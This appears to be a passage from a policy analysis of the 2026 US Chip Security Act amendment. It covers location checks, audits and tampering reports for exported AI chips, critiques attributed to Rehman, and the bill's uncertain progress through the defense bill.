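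The Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring something from the chips themselves, but its purpose is to stop smuggling. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a version of it to the annual US defense bill. That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for exported data-center AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo or to another country the department names.

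The operator or exporter could meet this requirement through on-site audits, a trusted company's statement that it still has all its chips, or a location check that sends signals between the chip and a trusted server. None of these measures what a chip is computing. The requirement also wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, so it wouldn't help find a hidden training run there.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would have required the department's final rule to include a duty to report evidence of tampering (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Under Huizenga's weaker June text, the rule "may include" one. In both versions, the duty concerns the mechanisms that detect diversion, so it wouldn't cover a false power reading from a chip that is where it should be.

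Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, also objects that the audits are "periodic" instead of random or at short notice, so an operator would have time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The bill would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because a future treaty could use it. A verifier can't monitor chips it doesn't know about, so the record might help more than any of the bill's security mechanisms.

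Congress had not settled the matter by early December. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's defense bill would probably include the act. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The final text could still differ from Huizenga's.

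Huizenga's version would also require the department to study stronger protections, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use. Such protections could make on-chip readings more trustworthy, though the bill doesn't require the readings themselves. The department would have two years to finish the first study and up to two more to require any improvements. If the bill became law in December 2026, exported chips might not need those improvements until the end of 2030.
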